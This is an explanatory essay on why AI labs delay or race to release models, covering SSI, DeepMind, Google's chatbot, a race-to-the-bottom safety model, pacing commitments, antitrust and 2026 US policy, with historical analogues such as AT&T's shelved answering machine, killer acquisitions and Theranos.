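Sutskever partly changed his mind. In the November 2025 interview, he still saw the appeal of going straight to superintelligence, because a lab that stays out of the market avoids the difficult compromises that competition forces on its rivals. But he gave several reasons why SSI might release something earlier. The research could take a long time, and people may need to see very powerful AI before they or their governments prepare for it, because it is hard to imagine. He also expected a superintelligence to keep learning from work in the world, as a person learns a job, so even the direct route would involve what FutureSearch quotes as a "gradual release".

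Even a lab with an unlimited endowment might find these reasons persuasive, because none depends on needing money. They also favor what an investor would want. But Sutskever said his view of what would be safe and useful had changed, which is a better reason to revise a plan than Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency. Someone who joined SSI because of its original promise would still have had no way to hold him to it.

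In the summer of 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model in August. Late that month Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, posted that he had access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the lab. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that others connected his post with Baker's remark and with an unverified rumor that a smaller lab had found a way for models to keep learning after training.

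Globes repeated the rumor and added, without giving a source, that SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. Such pressure would be unsurprising after two years, but Baker's podcast remark is not evidence of it. Investors also have reasons to create excitement about a company they partly own.

SSI launched nothing in August or after another round of rumors in October. According to FutureSearch, it had still released nothing by November 25, and no release was reported in the following ten days. FutureSearch put the chance of any public release or announcement before the end of 2026 at 3 percent, down from 38 percent in August. It also gave a 40 percent chance that SSI would show the public nothing through 2028. These are one company's judgments about a very secretive lab, and the large drop shows how heavily the August forecast had relied on a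 secondhand claim.

SSI has so far kept its promise, but it is unclear whether it has given anything up by doing so, because nobody outside the company knows if it has ever had a model worth selling.

### DeepMind and its parent's money

DeepMind, a London AI lab founded in 2010, had tried a different way to avoid selling products. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million and then paid for its research, so its AlphaGo and AlphaFold projects didn't need paying customers. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to win two DeepMind researchers a share of a Nobel Prize.

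DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, and its parent, Alphabet, forgave a debt of £1.1 billion. DeepMind reported its first profit, about £44 million, for 2020, when revenue tripled to £826 million. Nearly all of that revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, which used its research in their products. As with Western Electric's payments to Bell Labs, the amount depended on prices set within one group of companies, so the profit is weak evidence that DeepMind could have supported itself.

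DeepMind's founders wanted more protection than a friendly owner could give. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff that spring that the talks had ended. Google's managers reportedly saw little sense in giving the lab independence after spending so much on it.

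This is close to Grossman and Hart's case of a rich company that buys a laboratory and promises to leave it alone. The founders had sold the residual rights in 2014 and were trying to get them back, with little to offer in return. They could have threatened to leave, but a new lab would have needed someone else to provide several hundred million pounds a year. They might have got more before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement.

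In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team, which had worked much more closely with the company's products. Google said the merger would speed up its work on AI. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which announced Gemini, a family of models for Google's products, less than eight months later. DeepMind's staff kept their funding, but after nine years of mostly choosing its own problems, the lab became responsible for Google's main commercial AI models. Its founders had no legal right to prevent this.

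SSI's independence protects it from this kind of reorganization. But Google could cover DeepMind's losses from its advertising profits every year, while SSI has to persuade investors again when its money runs out.

### A large first round without a promise to wait

Thinking Machines Lab resembles SSI in several ways. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in early 2025. That July, it announced a first funding round of about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Nvidia later invested in it too, as part of an agreement to install at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems.

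Investors in Thinking Machines had a much shorter wait. In October 2025, less than three months after announcing the round, the company introduced Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing models to their own needs. It released its own first model for broad use in July 2026, a year after the funding announcement (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). The two billion dollars would have let Murati wait longer, but she had said when she announced the money that a first product would follow within months.

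## What happens to one lab's restraint when a rival releases first?

SSI has been able to stay out of the market partly because investors gave it billions of dollars. Google had far more money than SSI, but it stopped holding back its chatbot about ten weeks after a competitor launched one.

### Google's chatbot and ChatGPT

Two Google researchers built a capable chatbot years before ChatGPT appeared. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that executives feared releasing it would hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion. Google announced the underlying system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. Both researchers left that year and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

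OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that the system would give convincing but wrong answers.

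Less than two months later, Pichai promised investors a release "very soon". Bove (2023) reports in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* that Google launched a test version of its chatbot, Bard, the following week, on February 6, 2023. That was 68 days after ChatGPT's release. On February 8, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

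Alphabet made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, so Google could have kept LaMDA private for decades without needing revenue from it. But its reasons for waiting depended on what its competitors did. In the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* observed that OpenAI would now take the criticism Google had feared, while Google might lose the market if it delayed further. A rich parent company can keep a lab funded but may still be afraid of losing customers.

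Google was also cautious partly to protect its existing business, much as AT&T was slow to replace its old exchanges. Google had never promised to wait, so this case shows how easily a voluntary delay can end, but not whether Google would have kept a binding promise.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, model teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. The model has four variables:

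- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

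Suppose two teams are competing, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither team knows either team's capability. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, a gain of 0.01. It also adds a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety, so both do it.

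They stop at a safety level of 0.5. Winning is then worth only half as much, because half of all winners cause a disaster, so a further cut gains 0.005 and costs 0.005. Neither team wants a 50 percent chance of disaster, but neither can do better by changing its own choice. The general result, with a maximum of 1, is:

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

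| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. With enmity between teams at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill, at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

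The race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. When there are two teams, each considers losing as bad as a disaster, and everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead in capability, which averages only a third.

This result weakens the case for AI labs publishing their progress. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in their model cannot make agreements, so the result doesn't show that openness would be harmful if it helped labs agree to slow down.

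### More than one winner

The model assumes a single prize, but the chatbot market has had several winners. After Bard's poor start, Google recovered with Gemini, and Anthropic has prospered despite releasing Claude after ChatGPT. If coming second is tolerable, enmity is low. In the two-team example where nobody knows any team's capability, halving enmity removes the reason to cut safety altogether.

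If AI helps improve AI, a small lead might grow quickly, which could make the race more like the model again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had sped up drastically since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

The model also treats safety only as a handicap. A reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This seems right for ordinary reliability, since few customers want an AI agent that ignores instructions. The objection is less clearly right for rare disasters, because customers may not notice the risk until one happens.

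Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that commercial pressure also pushes companies to cut corners. He has an obvious interest in believing that his company's success makes the industry safer.

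Competition may reward only the kinds of safety that customers and recruits can see. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion in the meantime. A lab's decision to postpone training a model is even harder for outsiders to see than a falling grade.

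### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned" and safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In the race model, this amounts to zero enmity toward a rival that OpenAI trusts. If every team did the same, none would have a reason to cut safety.

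OpenAI's charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the conditions, and it seems unlikely that one would.

OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is close to AGI. It can judge how close a rival is only from what the rival reveals, and a lab close to AGI has good reason to be secretive. The rival must also be ahead. If three labs are about equally close, OpenAI can reasonably conclude that none of them will get there "before we do". Helping a rival would also cost OpenAI's investors and staff a great deal of money, which gives its leaders a reason to find the rival untrustworthy. The charter gives no outsider a way to challenge their judgment.

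### Slowing down only if others do

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, let the company revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI, a research organization, largely accepted this reasoning but warned that companies which had copied Anthropic's policy might now weaken theirs.

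In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It argued that a lab stopping alone would only change which lab led. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

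A promise to stop if everybody else does costs nothing until everybody else agrees, so it is weak evidence that a company would really stop. It can still be useful if it leads to a way of checking. In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
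3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun working with such evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei's assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

On November 30, Anthropic went slightly beyond its position that slowing down must be collective by adopting two measures on its own, which Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter *AI*. It delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Also, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

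The 14 days are less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that the offer was so inadequate it left him nearly speechless. Investors didn't seem to mind either measure, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Perhaps they expected the delays to cost little. If so, Anthropic has not yet shown that it would make an expensive sacrifice alone.

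Labs that agree to a shared limit also need a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that labs adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the idea of shared measures but warning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could presumably stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

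Any agreement would also have to include nearly every serious competitor. In the earlier example of the patient owner, a yearly risk of about 9 percent from a rival was enough to make waiting unprofitable.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

American labs also have to worry about antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing the reasons for them, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court could put a joint pause in this category because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

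Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
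| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with an auditor that can trigger a pause | Higher, because one lab's failed test stops another lab's work |
| Formal agreement | The labs promise one another to pause | Highest |

The features that would make a pause believable, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

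A court might refuse to consider safety even if it weighed benefits and harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, because most of the people at risk are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages if the company lost.

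On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Anthropic's Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Altman said his company would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these three statements as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation, though they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

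AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep smaller competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

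The suspicion is reasonable, because companies already ahead could profit from a rule that slows everyone. Google's delay of LaMDA protected both its reputation for accuracy and its advertising revenue, and an outsider could not have told how much each mattered. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He would prefer official guidance on narrow safety agreements or, better, a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, which companies could obey without conspiring with one another.

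### What the US government did in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the national security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify and, if it was, give the government access up to 30 days before release. The framework was voluntary, and Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that could support mandatory licensing.

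The government soon had more influence over releases than the word "voluntary" implied. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would, under pressure from the administration, at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration reportedly finished the unpublished framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

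On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable or its sister model, Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours. It restored them on July 1.

According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Amazon's chief executive brought the White House a report of a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so a large shareholder helped cause a product's withdrawal rather than its release. The White House called the problem very serious but kept its evidence classified. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed a technical account of the method, said the model was working as intended and that other public models could do the same.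 Cato Institute (2026) says the government relied on verbal evidence and that nobody reported an evaluation led by experts.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

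| Control | Legal force | Evidence required | Coverage of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Selling without approval is illegal | Trials showing that the drug is safe and effective | Every company that sells in the country |
| Framework for access before release | None on paper, though officials can apply pressure | A classified test of cyber capability | Developers that take part |
| June 12 order | Binding | None published | Anthropic only |
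| September accord | None | Internal controls and outside audits | Six American companies |

Of the three AI measures, only the June 12 order had legal force, but in other respects it was the least like drug approval. Before it sells anything, a drug company knows roughly what proof the regulator wants, whereas Anthropic had already released Fable and could not see the case against it. Its competitors kept selling models that, if Moussouris is right, could do the same thing. A lab that fears such an order may become more careful, but it gets no protection from rivals while it waits.

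The accord covers more of the competition, but auditing a company's controls doesn't make it delay a release. The framework for access before release comes closest to a release gate because officials examine a model before the public gets it. But they test mainly for cyber capability, and the standard is unpublished, so a company can't plan around it the way a drug developer plans around trials.

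All three measures also leave out Chinese labs, and RANE warns that limits on American models could help those labs win customers. Drug approval handles foreign competition better because a foreign company needs the FDA's permission to sell drugs to Americans, whereas an American can download a Chinese model's weights without anyone's approval.

In a June essay, Amodei called for binding tests before release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft. His November legislative proposals add outside audits and a limit on how quickly companies may use new models to build better ones. Such a law would bind American rivals, as drug approval rules bind drug companies, and would largely remove the antitrust problem. Restraining foreign labs would still require a separate agreement.

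## When does a protected delay harm the public?

A law that kept every lab from rushing would also protect a lab with a bad reason to wait. An organization with no rivals or impatient investors can hold back a dangerous product until it is safe, but it can also hold back a useful product that threatens its existing business, or conceal that its product doesn't work.

### Why a monopolist gains less from an invention

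Suppose a monopolist earns $80 million from its product, and an invention would let whoever controls the market earn $100 million. A newcomer who used the invention to take over the market would gain the full $100 million, but the monopolist would gain only $20 million because the new profit would replace the old. If development costs $50 million, only the newcomer would develop it.

Economists call this the *replacement effect*. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, derived it for inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. He assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market. A monopolist that expects a rival to invent may lose the $80 million anyway, so it has more reason to invent first. The effect should therefore be strong for a company like AT&T and weaker for an AI lab with several close competitors. *Product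 Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can even have the stronger incentive when the invention is a new product, because it can sell the new version alongside the old one.

The replacement effect explains why a monopolist might not pay to develop a product, but not why it would shelve a finished one, since an extra $20 million is still worth having. A monopolist would shelve a finished product only if it believed that releasing it would reduce its total profit.

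### AT&T's answering machine

AT&T's managers believed this about magnetic recording. In early 1934, Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a machine about six feet tall that answered the telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. For six months that year, people who called Bell Labs could leave a message after a recorded greeting, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. AT&T took another 17 years to offer the technology to customers. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995) dates the first magnetic answering machines on the American market slightly later, to 1953.

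The historian Mark Clark found the reasons in AT&T's archives. Wu's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* quotes memoranda in which managers predicted that people would use the telephone much less if they knew a machine might be recording them. They thought businessmen might fear that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract, and other callers might avoid obscene or shady subjects. The American Telegraphone Company, which had failed to sell an earlier magnetic recorder and had its own reasons to blame AT&T, claimed that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business.

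If the monopolist in the example lost a third of its $80 million and gained $20 million from answering machines, its profit would fall to about $73 million. The monopolist would therefore shelve the machine even if development had cost nothing. A company that sold only answering machines would lose no call revenue, but AT&T could keep such companies out of the market. Recording History's *AT&T’s Response* describes how AT&T and its federal regulator banned other companies' machines for years. In 1936 AT&T offered a more expensive substitute, which forwarded calls to live operators.

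Wu writes that AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage. Recording History gives a milder account, in which Bell Labs found a small market for its tape recorders but neglected the technology. Either way, customers waited a long time for a working machine.

AT&T's worry about privacy was reasonable, since many people object to being secretly recorded. But a rule requiring consent could have addressed that worry without stopping callers from leaving messages willingly, as the ban did. The prediction about lost business was wrong, and AT&T's secrecy had kept outsiders from challenging it.

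### What others did with Bell's patents

Government investigators reported in 1934 that the Bell System used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patented inventions it controlled. Bell Labs' research was broad and many results had no use in telephones, so this does not prove that the company suppressed the rest. The 1956 antitrust settlement, which made AT&T license its existing patents without royalties, gives better evidence of what other companies could have done with those inventions.

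The settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents. The 2017 draft of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* compares 4,533 of them with about 70,000 patents from other owners. The comparison patents were from the same years and technical classes, and had the same number of citations before 1949, when the government sued. Until 1954, later inventors cited the two groups about equally often. Other companies began citing the Bell patents more in 1955, when they could already have expected the settlement. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

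Over the first five years, the settlement raised citations to Bell's patents by 17 percent. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. Bell's royalties had been low, at 1 to 6 percent of sales, so the trouble of negotiating a license may have deterred small inventors as much as the price did. Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but this should affect both groups.

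The increase was entirely outside telecommunications, although 42 percent of the freed patents were in that field. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. An inventor could now use Bell's telephone patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Opening a withheld technology therefore does little good if its owner still controls access to customers.

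The result does not mean that governments should routinely free companies' patents. AT&T had already done this research, and its subscribers kept paying for more through their telephone bills. Companies that rely on patents might do less research if governments did so, as Kydland and Prescott warned.

### Buying a rival's drug to stop it

A company can also buy another company's invention to stop its development. Suppose a newcomer's drug needs another $25 million of development, after which it would earn $50 million and cut the established company's profit from $80 million to $30 million. Ignoring the risk of failure, the project is worth $25 million to the newcomer. If the established company buys and finishes the drug, it earns $100 million from both drugs and spends $25 million on development, leaving $75 million before the purchase price. If it buys the drug and drops it, it keeps $80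 million before the purchase price. That is $50 million more than it would earn if the newcomer finished the drug, so it could pay up to $50 million to buy the drug and drop it.

In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma looked for such deals among 16,015 drug projects that companies began between 1989 and 2010. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same condition that worked in the same way, such as two blood pressure drugs that both block calcium channels. About 23 percent of the acquired projects overlapped.

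In a given year after a takeover, 13.4 percent of overlapping projects showed signs of development, compared with 17.5 percent of other acquired projects. To estimate how many deals had aimed to end a project, the economists assumed that a share *n* of the overlapping projects had no chance of development and that the rest did as well as other acquired projects:

13.4 = (1 − *n*) × 17.5

This gives an *n* of 23.4 percent. Since 22.7 percent of acquired projects overlapped, about 5.3 percent of all acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", or 46 a year. If the remaining overlapping projects would have done as well as projects nobody acquired, the share rises to 7.4 percent, or 63 a year.

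The pattern also held when the acquired company had just one drug, which weakens the innocent explanation that buyers were keeping only the best of several. Buyers also didn't seem to be mainly after the scientists, since only 22 percent of the acquired companies' inventors went to work for them. The decline was concentrated among the buyers with the most to protect, those that faced few competing drugs or whose own patents had long to run. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the American antitrust authorities.

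In 2013, for example, Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a possible competitor to its drug Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. Questcor did not develop Synacthen, and the Federal Trade Commission later accused the company of buying it to protect Acthar's monopoly.

Most of these projects would have failed anyway. If each of the 46 yearly deals ended the development of one drug with the usual 8 percent chance of approval, patients lost about four new drugs a year. Cunningham and colleagues cannot say whether such takeovers harm society overall, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new companies.

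*Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission, found 240 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018 that brought together closely overlapping projects. In 89 of them (37 percent), a company then ended one of the projects for no clear technical or safety reason. These 89 deals can't be assumed to be killer acquisitions, because public information was rarely enough to establish why a company had stopped.

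### Theranos and the missing product

Theranos, an American company founded in 2003, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It developed its technology mostly in secret before offering tests to the public in 2013. Investors put in more than $700 million and at one point valued the company at $9 billion. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, held shares with 100 votes each, so neither the investors nor the directors could remove her.

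The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2015 that Theranos ran most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Its own device could perform only a few of them, and did so unreliably. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from the device, and federal regulators revoked its California laboratory's license. Theranos closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

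Until Theranos began selling a product that was not ready, it looked much like a patient company protecting a valuable invention. It called its methods trade secrets and published almost no data that other scientists could check. Founder control did not cause the fraud, but it removed one way of stopping it. Several of the largest investors were wealthy families with little experience of medical technology, so Theranos had patient funding but lacked the informed owners who seem to help research elsewhere.

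Honest companies also keep secrets, so Safe Superintelligence's silence is not evidence of fraud.

### What people lose while they wait

Regulators can also keep useful products from the public. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He also argued that patients had lost far more from this than they had gained from avoiding useless drugs. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell used the term "drug lag" for the years Americans waited for medicines already on sale in Britain.

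Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. Part of the decline may therefore have come from harder science or stricter testing by the companies. But Peltzman was right to count the patients who went without new drugs. Regulators can usually expect to hear about people harmed by a drug they approved, but they are less likely to hear about people who died waiting for a good drug, because those patients rarely knew it existed.

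The usual counterexample is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by asking for more evidence of its safety. But she acted under the older law, so the case supports safety testing better than it supports the 1962 requirement that Peltzman criticized.

Whether to wait depends heavily on whether a release can be undone. Suppose a product has a 95 percent chance of bringing the public $10 million of benefit a year and a 5 percent chance of being harmful, and one more year of testing would show which. Waiting that year costs the public 0.95 × $10 million, or $9.5 million, on average.

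| If the product is harmful | Total harm | Expected harm from releasing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can recall it | $40 million | $2 million | Release |
| Nobody can recall it | $300 million | $15 million | Wait one year |

If the test took two years, waiting would cost $19 million, and releasing the product would be better even without a recall. Irreversible harm can therefore justify a limited delay without justifying an indefinite one. For harms large enough to threaten a whole society, a much smaller probability would justify waiting, but the estimates would be far less certain.

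### Signs of a justified delay

Outsiders can rarely know why a company is delaying a product, but they can check for several signs that tend to distinguish a delay for safety from one that protects profits or hides failure. One is whether the company said in advance what would make the product ready. A drug company must agree with regulators on what its trials should measure. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it named safeguards against dangerous outputs as its condition for wider release. AT&T never told customers what would make an answering machine acceptable. A vague condition is little better than none, because the company can always decide that it hasn't met it.

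Whether a delay harms the public also depends partly on whether an independent inspector can examine the product and the reasons for withholding it. Public information rarely shows why a company ended a drug project, and historians found AT&T's memoranda only about 60 years later. An inspector who sees the test results and the internal discussion can tell the public whether the product works and whether the stated reason is genuine, while keeping dangerous details confidential.

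A justified delay should have an end condition, such as a test result or a date by which the company must release the product, abandon it or explain why it needs longer. A drug company that abandons a project because it no longer fits its strategy can still offer the rights to another developer. Refusing to sell them at any reasonable price suggests that the company wants to keep the drug off the market.

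Finally, outsiders can ask who gains from the wait. AT&T expected to keep its telephone revenue, and Questcor kept its monopoly. A company's reasons for waiting are more believable if it gives up substantial sales, provided it has something to sell. But a company can profit from a delay that is also good for the public, as Google may have done when it held back an unreliable chatbot that threatened its search business. When the owner gains from waiting, outsiders have more reason to insist on an independent check and an end date.
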